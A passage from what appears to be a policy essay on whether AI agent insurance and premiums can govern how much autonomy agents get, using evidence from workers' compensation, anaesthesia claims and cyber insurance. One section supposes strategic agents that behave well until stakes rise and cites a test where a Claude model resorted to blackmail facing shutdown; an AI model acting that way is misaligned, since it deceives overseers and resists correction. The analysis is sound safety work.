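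NCCI's example employer is already past that point for small injuries, because its primary losses get a weight of 79%. If its premium before the modification is $100,000 a year, a $5,000 injury adds about $2,240 a year for three years, or $6,700 in total. The employer would save about $1,700 by paying the bill itself and keeping the injury off its record.

Deployers could find it easier than employers to hide losses. An injured worker knows about the injury, but a customer who gets a refund for an agent's mistake may never learn that an agent was involved. Hiding a loss is still risky because insurers usually require prompt notice of a possible claim, and they may refuse to pay if they hear of it only after a private settlement fails and the customer sues.

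At a weight of 20%, the deployer has no reason to hide claims, but experience rating also gives it little reason to prevent them. Preventing a typical $10,000 loss saves it the $5,000 deductible and about $1,500 in later premiums, so the deductible provides more than three times as much incentive as the experience rating.

### Monitored drivers

An insurer that can observe behaviour can base premiums on it without waiting for a claim. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a programme in which customers of a major US car insurer let it track their driving briefly in return for a possible discount later. Their data covered more than a million customers between 2012 and 2016, according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*.

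Drivers who chose monitoring were already safer than those who declined, and they became 30% safer still while the insurer was tracking them. The study's main strength is separating these two effects. Suppose that, without monitoring, the volunteers would have had 8 crashes a year per 100 drivers and everyone else 10. Monitoring would lower the volunteers' figure to 5.6, 44% below everyone else's. An insurer that compared only the two groups would attribute the whole gap to monitoring, although the volunteers would have had 20% fewer crashes without it.

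This result came from observing how people drove. The 30% figure applies to volunteers during the tracking period, so it does not show that they stayed careful afterwards or that reluctant drivers would respond as well. Feedback is also less direct for agents. A driver who brakes too hard can brake more gently the next day, but a deployer that sees a poor score has to work out which instruction, permission or check to change.

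### Leaking fuel tanks

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) studies underground fuel tanks, which can contaminate water supplies when they leak. One state closed its public fund for clean-up costs, and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. The published version (2011) compares individual facilities over 14 years, using changes in how owners financed clean-ups.

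The switch to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%. Over eight years the state avoided more than 3,000 leaks, which saved over $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental harm, or roughly $130,000 per leak. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* explains that government funds of this kind do not charge each participant according to its risk. Private insurers set prices by risk, which gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before an accident.

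This is probably the best evidence that a premium can prevent accidents, but the premium had its effect through equipment. An owner could lower the risk by replacing a bad tank, without first building a record of leaks or leak-free years. The result supports the kind of schedule rating that sellers of AI agent insurance describe more than it supports experience rating.

Trout cites the study as evidence that buying insurance can reduce serious pollution. That overstates the finding a little, because owners already had cover from the state fund. The study shows that private cover with risk-based prices led to fewer leaks than public cover without them, not that insured owners were safer than they would have been with no cover. For frequent, minor pollution, Trout reports that insurance has sometimes increased the harm and at best reduced it slightly.

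### What anaesthetists learned from pooled claims

Claims can also improve safety without changing the premium of the person who caused them. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists were 3% of insured US doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries, and their premiums were rising sharply. The American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project in response. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes how volunteer anaesthetists visited insurers and summarised finished cases on a standard form, without names. By 1999 they had summarised more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

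These files contained much more than a loss run. A typical one included the hospital and anaesthesia records, staff statements, expert reviews and the amount paid. Among the first 900 claims, the researchers found 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. Six died and the other eight had permanent brain damage, even though staff had responded appropriately. Such cases were too rare for any one hospital to notice the pattern. After seeing it in the claims, the researchers recommended giving adrenaline earlier.

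In the project's largest finding, Caplan, Posner and colleagues (1990) attributed 522 of 1,541 claims to breathing problems (*Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia*). Of the patients in those claims, 85% died or suffered brain damage, and reviewers thought better monitoring could have prevented 72% of the injuries. The society's standards committee considered this evidence when it wrote rules requiring devices to measure blood oxygen and to confirm that a breathing tube is in the right place.

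Trout and colleagues report that doctors who adopted the recommended practices had their premiums cut by 15% to 25%, and that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The project's own data cannot confirm that fall. Cheney points out that nobody knew how many anaesthetics the insured doctors had given, so nobody could calculate a rate from the claims. The share of claims involving death or brain damage also fell, but that could be because minor claims became more common.

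Two other trends suggest a real improvement. Anaesthetists' premiums fell considerably, and the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF 2001) reports that payments became fewer and, after adjusting for inflation, smaller.

The kinds of injury that declined also give evidence about the cause. The new monitors should help staff notice that a patient is not getting enough air or that a tube has gone into the oesophagus, but they should not make it easier to insert a tube into a difficult airway. Severe claims for the first two problems fell after monitoring spread, while those for difficult airways stayed about the same. But Cheney warns that old claims cannot prove cause and effect, and that the society might have adopted the rules even without the claims.

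Pooled claims helped find the problem, and required equipment probably did most to solve it. An insurer of agents could copy this approach but would need to move much faster. Claims reached the database about five years after the injury, and a model that changes every four months would go through 15 releases in that time.

### Insurers as private regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of a regulator's work, including deciding which safety measures are worthwhile, monitoring customers and investigating accidents. Insurers have a commercial reason to do this, because they keep the money saved by preventing losses after selling a policy, and lower losses let them offer cheaper cover and win customers. US car insurers, for instance, developed crash tests long before the government's road safety agency did,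 and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and credit much of this to design changes prompted by insurers' ratings.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have good reasons not to try to make their customers safer. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival that paid nothing can win that customer at renewal by offering a lower premium. Safety demands can also drive customers away, and an insurer that gives bad advice may be liable for the result.

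Abraham and Schwarcz also object to counting deductibles as a success for insurance. They argue that the policyholder takes care because that part of the loss is uninsured. Trout partly agrees, but argues that even a small deductible can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour. The objection is strong for the deployer in the example, since most of its incentive comes from the uninsured $5,000.

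The historical record does not settle the argument. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that US workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after new laws made employers responsible for injuries and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers. Trout attributes the fall to improvements in technology and safety practices, some of which employers would have made anyway. Because so much else changed over those two decades, the fall is much weaker evidence than the fuel tank study.

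### Cyber insurers and their customers' security

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it did little to reduce customers' risk. Insurers learned little from questionnaires, so they set most premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often got no discount. Better checks were hard to introduce because brokers and customers wanted to keep the process quick and could go to a competitor.

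Claims data did not solve the problem either, because insurers often lacked reliable information on which safeguards were in place when an incident happened. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute part of this gap to the lawyers that insurers provide after an incident, who sometimes prefer not to record such details because an opponent could use them in court.

Trout answers that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could have blunted the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021 if reinsurers had pressed for such requirements earlier. This is plausible, but they do not compare similar companies with and without the requirements.

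Loss ratios cannot fill that gap, because an insurer with a low ratio may have made its customers safer or may have chosen customers who were already safer. The ratios differ widely between cyber insurers. Among insurers writing the largest and most complex policies, the worst ratios in some years reached about 130%, according to Trout, four times the market's average for 2017.

Suppose every company pays a premium of $100,000 a year, careful companies cost their insurer $30,000 a year in claims, and careless ones cost $70,000. An insurer with 80% careful customers has a loss ratio of 38%, and an insurer with 20% has 62%, though neither has prevented any attacks. If the first insurer then attracts some of the second's careful customers, the gap widens but total losses stay the same.

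Higher prices, narrower policies and luck can also lower a loss ratio. The insurers with the worst loss ratios usually recovered within a year or two, which fits bad luck or a price rise better than a lasting difference in customers' security. To find out whether an insurer prevents losses, researchers would have to follow companies before and after the insurer started monitoring them, and compare them with similar companies it did not monitor.

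Cyber policies also leave customers with strong reasons to avoid an attack. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach. This limits moral hazard, but it also means a change in premium may add little to a company's existing incentive.

### Why an insurer may prefer lawyers to engineers

A liability insurer pays what its customer owes, which can be much less than the harm the customer caused. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $1 million for incidents that do $3 million of harm. For the same fee, it can hire lawyers who would cut its payments by 40% or engineers who would prevent 30% of the incidents. The lawyers would save it $400,000 and the engineers $300,000, so it hires the lawyers, even though the engineers would have prevented $900,000 of harm.

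Trout describes cases in which lawyers supplied by cyber insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that had been attacked. This made the company less likely to lose a lawsuit but also less able to fix the weakness. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers of AI companies to behave the same way, for instance by demanding symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

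Trout, who is usually more optimistic about insurers, agrees that this is a serious problem and would solve it through the law. Disclosure rules make incidents harder to hide. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful, leaves lawyers less to argue about. Under the more common negligence standard, courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do. A single insurer covering the whole industry could then lose money by funding better safeguards, because those safeguards would raise the standard all its customers have to meet.

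### When insurance is likely to reduce harm

Trout considers insurers successful as regulators only if insured companies cause less harm than they would without insurance. An insurer's safety work must therefore outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. Trout cites a 2004 study that found strong evidence of such moral hazard in car insurance.

Trout thinks insurance is most likely to make companies safer where they would have too little reason to be careful without it, for example because they could not pay for a disaster they caused. Insurers also have to work at reducing risk, which they tend to do for a few large customers and for potentially ruinous losses. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Mutuals and specialist insurers have the best records of improving safety, which even Abraham and Schwarcz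 accept. An insurer with little competition also keeps more of the benefit from its safety work, as with the nuclear pool's inspections.

Today's agent policies meet only some of these standards. Their sellers are often specialists that test what they insure, but these sellers compete with one another, and the largest published limit is $50 million. Many of their customers are small businesses, which rarely get individual attention. Cover for ransom payments can also make a company a more attractive target for criminals. Experience rating is weaker when claims arrive years after a mistake, since the people who made the mistake may have left before the premium rises. CSIS describes US insurers as currently "regulating by withdrawal", because they are excluding AI losses instead of setting standards for cover.

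*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with and without AI insurance, using a language model to make decisions for 300 imaginary companies over 300 simulated days. With insurance, 84% of companies ended up using AI, compared with 75% without it, and the average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.33 to 1.33. The simulation held moral hazard constant, so it cannot show whether insured companies would become more or less careful. If incidents rose in line with adoption, there would be about 13% more of them, even though fewer companies went bankrupt.

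Supporters of private regulation also disagree about who should judge an AI developer's safety. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that developers shouldn't choose their own private auditors because those auditors would have a conflict of interest. Weil would instead require liability insurance, so that the assessor's own money is at stake. But unless the law limits the choice, developers can shop around for insurers too, and the cyber insurance market shows how competition for customers can weaken insurers' safety checks.

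## Whether premiums could decide how much autonomy an agent gets

Premiums might also affect a narrower decision than how careful a company is in general: whether a person has to approve what its agent does. The proposal is that an agent may act with less human review if its deployer can buy cover for that level of autonomy at a price worth paying, and that a good claims record lowers the price. A deployer would then drop review when:

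cost of review > rise in premium + rise in the losses it bears itself

Xu and colleagues state a similar test for automation as a whole, in which the expected benefit has to exceed the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes tying premiums to a measured level of agency, so a highly independent system in a sensitive field would cost more to insure unless its developer added safety mechanisms.

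### How a policy could price autonomy

Zhu calls autonomy a "first-order rating variable" because an agent with more authority can cause claims more often and make each one more expensive. Zhu's autonomy scale has five levels, and the table adds invented yearly premiums for the deployer with 40 customer-service agents.

| Level | What the system does | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Drafts text or code and gives advice | $8,000 |
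| Copilot | Uses tools and prepares actions, but a person approves the important ones | $30,000 |
| Autonomous agent | Makes transactions, changes files and contacts outsiders alone | $55,000 |
| Multi-agent system | Several agents divide up and coordinate the work | $90,000 |
| Cyber-physical agent | Controls robots, vehicles or buildings | Separate cover for injury and damage |

An insurer could not set premiums from the scale alone. A group of agents that summarises documents ranks above a single agent that makes payments, though the group could do much less damage. Zhu would therefore also rate specific permissions, such as the authority to move money, change live systems or decide on loans and job applications.

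The policy would turn these permissions into conditions of cover. In Zhu's sample clauses, cover applies only to listed systems and functions, with the tools and permissions the insurer has approved. By default, the deployer must keep documented human confirmation, or an equivalent control, for important transactions, outside communications, code releases and changes to login credentials. It must also tell the insurer about any change that materially expands the agent's autonomy or removes an approval step. If a deployer paid the copilot price but let its agents work alone without telling the insurer, the insurer might not pay its claims.

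Zhu warns against wording so strict that a routine model update or a trivial lapse cancels coverage. Strict conditions can also leave an injured person with nothing, if the insurer refuses a claim because the deployer broke a condition and the deployer has no money.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) extends this idea by having software price each action before the agent carries it out. The deployer sets aside a reserve. The software compares the proposed action with a fixed safe alternative and calculates a cautious charge for the difference. If the charge fits within what remains of the reserve, the software allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the safe alternative, for example by turning a large refund into a draft for a person to approve, or a deletion into a logged request. A larger reserve therefore gives the agent more autonomy.

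Chen tried this on database changes, customer refunds, and published records of retail and airline service agents. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority was 22 times as large in the most demanding setting as in the least demanding one. In a live test with three AI models and a real database, the software prevented all losses when the reserve was low. The models differed in how many further actions they proposed after a refusal, so Chen concludes that an insurer should consider which model an agent uses.

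The method depends on charging roughly the right amount for each action. Payments below a fixed cap also carry no charge, so a deployer would seem to need another control to guard against a fault that made its agents slightly too generous on thousands of small refunds.

### Dropping human review

Suppose the deployer with 40 agents pays people $50,000 a year to check the agents' decisions on refunds and customer accounts. Without these checks, expected harm would rise by $60,000 a year, but only $20,000 of that would become insured claims. Assume the other $40,000 falls on people who are never compensated, such as customers who lose small sums and do not complain. The premium would rise by $25,000 to cover the insured claims and a $5,000 loading.

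| Who | Yearly effect of dropping review | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Saves $50,000 on review, pays $25,000 more in premium | +$25,000 |
| Insurer | Collects $25,000, pays $20,000 in claims | +$5,000 |
| People without compensation | Suffer $40,000 of harm | −$40,000 |
| Society as a whole | Saves $50,000 on review, suffers $60,000 of harm | −$10,000 |

The deployer drops review and saves $25,000, while society loses $10,000. If the insurer's $5,000 goes on administration and not profit, society loses $15,000.

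The insurer estimated its own claims correctly, so it has made no mistake. Xu and colleagues' rule for controls would lead to the same decision. It calls for review only when review costs less than the claims it prevents, and here review costs $50,000 and prevents $20,000 in claims. Under a rule that counted all the harm, the reviewers would be kept, because they prevent $60,000 in harm.

At $1.25 of premium per dollar of claims, the premium alone would make the deployer keep review only if at least $40,000 of the $60,000 in harm became insured claims. The loading can also make the deployer keep review that costs more than the harm it prevents. If dropping review added only $45,000 of harm and the policy covered all of it, the premium would rise by $56,250, and the deployer would keep its reviewers even though society would be $5,000 better off without them.

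Claims would have to be far above the expected level before premiums made it cheaper to return the agents to human review. With expected claims of $39,500 a year and a credibility weight of 0.2 on three years of claims, one extra claim at the $100,000 limit would add about $9,300 to the $55,000 premium. Dropping review remains cheaper until the autonomous price is $50,000 above the copilot price. If the insurer raised only the autonomous price, claims would have to reach about 3.3 times the expected level to create that gap. If it raised both prices by the same percentage, both would have to double, which would require claims at six times the expected level.

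### What the argument assumes

A premium would lead deployers to the right decision about review if five premises were true:

1. The premium tracks expected harm.
2. Without insurance, the deployer would bear that harm.
3. The deployer responds to the price.
4. The price moves before serious harm occurs.
5. The harm left uninsured is small.

### Whether the premium tracks expected harm

Insurers lose money if they charge too little for autonomy, so they have good reason to price it carefully. They can also check many of the relevant facts, such as which permissions an agent has and which of its actions need approval. To inform a decision about how much review an agent needs, they mainly need to know how much the risk differs between two levels of autonomy. Many unknowns, such as how often the deployer's customers sue, affect the price at both levels and partly cancel out in the comparison.

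The deployer's claims record is a poor guide to this difference because it includes only the agents' errors that reviewers missed. The reviewers' corrections are better evidence, but only if the reviewers are paying attention. If the agents propose 1,000 wrong decisions a year and reviewers catch 900, dropping review would increase the errors that get through from 100 to 1,000. If reviewers catch only 200, it would increase them from 800 to 1,000. An insurer that saw only 200 corrections might mistake poor reviewing for unusually good agents.

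The insurance broker Lockton warned in November 2026 that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to underwrite and price differently as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, 2026). An insurer that gives a discount for human approval therefore needs evidence that the approval works. It could have the deployer plant known errors among the decisions sent for approval and count how many the reviewers catch.

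Even with such evidence, a moderate pricing error can reverse the deployer's decision. If the policy in the example covered all $60,000 of added harm, the premium should rise by $75,000. If the insurer underestimated the added claims by more than a third, the increase would be less than the $50,000 cost of review, and the deployer would drop the review.

Trout replies that insurers who cannot price a company's technology precisely can still make cover conditional on safeguards, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. Trout suggests they could require AI companies to adopt particular defences against prompt injection. This would probably help, but the insurer would then be limiting the agent through a rule, which it could get wrong just as a regulator could, and the premium would matter much less.

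### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The law already makes deployers bear some of the cost of their agents' mistakes, as the Air Canada ruling did on a small scale. A deployer can also lose business if the people harmed are its customers. Trout argues that this market pressure works less well for outsiders, who have no purchases to withhold, so liability matters more for them.

Liability has little effect on a firm that could not pay the damages. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10,000. It has no financial reason to pay $200,000 or more a year for full cover.

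The table shows what the firm would pay on average if the law required it to buy insurance. It assumes that the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected claims and that the firm loses its assets if the harm exceeds the policy limit.

| Policy limit | Yearly premium | Firm's own expected loss | Total | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 5% |
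| $5 million | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | 30% |
| $20 million | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | 100% |

If human review cost $100,000 a year and prevented the harm, only the $20 million policy would give the firm a sufficient reason to keep the review.

A higher limit can also increase moral hazard, which Trout says depends mainly on the policy limit. The firm with $20 million of cover has nothing of its own at stake, so it has an incentive to keep review only if the insurer would notice that review had been dropped and charge for it. If the insurer would not notice, full cover could make the firm less careful than no cover.

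Some economists point out that a firm close to bankruptcy may take more care than this simple account suggests. The firm might have lost the money it spends on precautions to the victims anyway, so a dollar of precaution costs it less than a dollar. The effect is small for rare disasters. If the yearly chance of bankruptcy is 1%, a dollar of precaution still costs the firm about 99 cents.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when firms could not pay for the damage they cause. Trout cites strong evidence from environmental liability that such firms take less care, including a study of drilling companies in which an insurance requirement improved outcomes. A customer could impose a similar requirement by contract. Either kind of requirement is limited to the cover that insurers are willing to sell.

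### Whether deployers respond to the price

A premium for each level of autonomy would at least let the deployer easily compare the extra premium with its reviewers' wages, since both are in the same budget. Tomei and colleagues give the example of owners of commercial buildings, who responded to rising premiums by installing new roofs and making other improvements. But some owners also chose higher deductibles, which lowered their premiums without making the buildings any safer. The study of leaking fuel tanks is better evidence that owners reduce risk when its price rises.

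Agents could be valuable enough to make the premium almost irrelevant. If letting an agent work without review allowed a deployer to handle $2 million more business a year, the deployer would hardly notice an extra $25,000 in premium. Trout expects overconfident founders and competition for market share to push leading AI developers to take too much risk, and similar pressures could affect the companies that use their models.

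Supporters of the proposal can reply that the premium is not meant to stop valuable automation. If dropping review produces $2 million of benefit and $60,000 of harm, a deployer that pays the higher premium and goes ahead has made the right choice. It needs to stop only when the harm exceeds the benefit, and an accurate premium would then be high enough to affect its decision.

This reply depends on the deployer buying the cover. If insurance is voluntary, a deployer that thinks the premium for autonomous operation is too high can let its agents work alone without insurance, instead of paying the premium or keeping its reviewers. A firm with few assets would find this especially attractive. A premium can therefore limit autonomy only if a law, a lender or a customer prevents uninsured agents from doing the work.

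### Careless and strategic failures

The price can serve as a warning only if small failures come before large ones. That is realistic for careless failures, the mistakes an agent makes at some rate in ordinary work, such as misreading an invoice or quoting the wrong refund policy. In the earlier example, the 40 agents fail about 1,000 times a year, or 83 times a month. If a new model version doubled that rate, good logs would show about 167 failures in the first month, and an insurer with access to them could raise the price within weeks. An insurer that waited for claims could take years to notice, because claims would rise only from two a year to four.

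A clean record is also reasonable evidence that an agent rarely fails through carelessness. If it completes 10,000 independent tasks without a careless failure, the rate of such failures is below 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

The record is much weaker evidence about strategic failure, in which an agent behaves well until the stakes change. It might handle small payments correctly for years, because it would gain nothing by misusing them or because somebody would notice, and then misuse a much larger permission. Employers face the same problem when a bookkeeper who has always been honest with petty cash gets access to the company's main account.

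Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent is strategic. If strategic and ordinary agents behave identically on small tasks, 10,000 clean tasks leave that estimate at 1%. If ordinary agents average one careless mistake per 10,000 tasks and strategic agents make none, the same record raises the estimate to 2.7%, because a strategic agent is then more likely to have a clean record. Experience rating would still lower the premium, which would encourage the deployer to give the agent more authority.

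Nobody can estimate from insurance claims how common such agents are. Developers have seen some relevant behaviour in tests. In one that Zhu cites, a Claude model resorted to blackmail in an artificial scenario where it faced being shut down. The test does not show that the model would do this at work, but it does show that a model under unusual pressure can do things one would not predict from its record in customer service.

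A clean record can also mislead when the agent isn't behaving strategically. If its refund limit rises from $500 to $50,000, fraudsters who had ignored it may spend months looking for a weakness, even if it handles honest requests exactly as before.

A deployer could raise an agent's permissions in small steps and let the insurer review the price after each one. This works well if problems grow gradually with the stakes, but it does not help if the agent or an attacker waits until the last step to cause harm. Realistic tests at high stakes may reveal more if the agent cannot tell it is being tested. Otherwise the deployer has to limit the damage in advance, for instance by requiring human approval for any payment it could not afford to lose, however cheap the insurance has become.

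### Harm that no policy covers

For many business agents, the uninsured part of the harm may be small. When an agent pays the wrong supplier or damages a customer's data, the loss is mostly financial, the victim knows about it, and a contract or court can determine who owes what. If the policy has few exclusions and a high enough limit, the premium will reflect most of the harm.

The premium will still leave out losses that victims never notice or think too small to claim, which account for the $40,000 in the example. It also leaves out losses that exceed the policy's limit or fall under an exclusion, and insurers are particularly likely to exclude failures that hit many policyholders at once. Changes in the law can also make premiums a worse guide to harm. If legislators made it harder to sue over agents' mistakes, claims and premiums would fall, and deployers would have more reason to drop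 review even though the agents were no safer. Trout considers whether insurers might lobby for such changes, but cites a study of US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of their influence.

A regulator could correct the price by adding a fee for the uninsured harm. In the example, any fee above $25,000 would make dropping review more expensive than keeping it. A fee equal to the full $40,000 would bring the cost of dropping review to $65,000.

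To set the fee, the regulator would have to estimate how much harm never becomes a claim, which insurers' claims data would not show. The regulator would also need to know how well review works at each kind of deployer. This is much of the work that a market for autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary, although even a rough estimate could improve on a premium that leaves out uninsured harm.

### Insurance as the sole gate

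Saparning's *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) comes closest to making insurance a condition for deploying any high-risk AI system. Each deployment would get scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with its intended purpose, effects on outsiders, human control and quality of records. It would get a certificate only if every score reached a threshold for its country and field. An assessor could also approve a deployment on conditions, such as a mandatory human veto.

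Saparning calls insurance the "primary enforcement engine" of this system. Insurers would refuse to cover uncertified systems and could require a system's certificate to be withdrawn after an incident. They would start with hospitals, power grids, ports, autonomous vehicles and financial clearing in 2026 and 2027, and legislators would add legal requirements from 2027.

The certificate would limit autonomy more than the premium would. One clear advantage is that a high accuracy score could not make up for having no way to shut the agent down. A premium combines all the risks into one price, so a deployer can pay extra for poor control and deploy the agent anyway.

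Saparning argues that an uninsurable system would be commercially unusable. That is true only where someone requires insurance, since a large company can pay its own losses and a small one can risk bankruptcy. Saparning also presents no loss data showing that systems with higher scores cause fewer claims. Without such data, an insurer that ignored the certificate could win customers by charging less, as happened with security requirements in cyber insurance.

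### Insurance as one condition among several

Most of the other proposals give insurance a smaller role. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes that regulators set disclosure rules and a minimum level of cover, while insurers use prices to encourage compliance. Trout also thinks private and public regulation could complement each other. For example, the threat of government action can keep private rules effective.

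*Acting with AI* (2026) says that insurance can settle who pays, but it leaves the question of who is responsible, and why, to liability law. Insurers could use records of an agent's interactions to discount premiums for safeguards and raise them where nothing limits how far the agent can drift from its task. But the paper warns that insurance risks moral hazard unless liability also depends on factors such as whether someone verified the agent's constraints.

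Under this arrangement, a deployer might need to carry insurance, pass a test and get human approval for certain actions. A legal duty to review the agents' decisions would correct the error in the human-review example and save society $10,000 a year. But the same duty would waste $20,000 a year at a deployer whose reviewers cost $50,000 and prevented only $30,000 of harm. Fixed rules therefore make sense for actions that could do severe or irreversible damage, and premiums for influencing the many smaller decisions where losses from a mistake are affordable and will eventually show up in claims.

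### Insurance as a source of information

Tomei and colleagues want standard disclosures about AI systems, and they expect insurers' pricing to give companies and outsiders a more accurate picture of the risks. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society, and they recognise that insurers will struggle to assess opaque systems and failures in models that many companies share.

A regulator could collect the prices insurers charge at each level of autonomy, along with their exclusions, refusals and claims by model version. If most insurers doubled the premium when an agent could pay suppliers without approval, the regulator would have a reason to examine that permission. It would also have to read the policy terms, because a low premium is no evidence that the underlying model is safe if the policy excludes that model's failures. Several insurers refusing to cover the same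 risk may be more informative than any premium.

Trout acknowledges that effective private regulation could crowd out public regulation and stop governments from building their own expertise. Without that expertise, a regulator would find it hard to tell whether premiums for autonomous agents had fallen because the agents were safer or because insurers were competing for customers.
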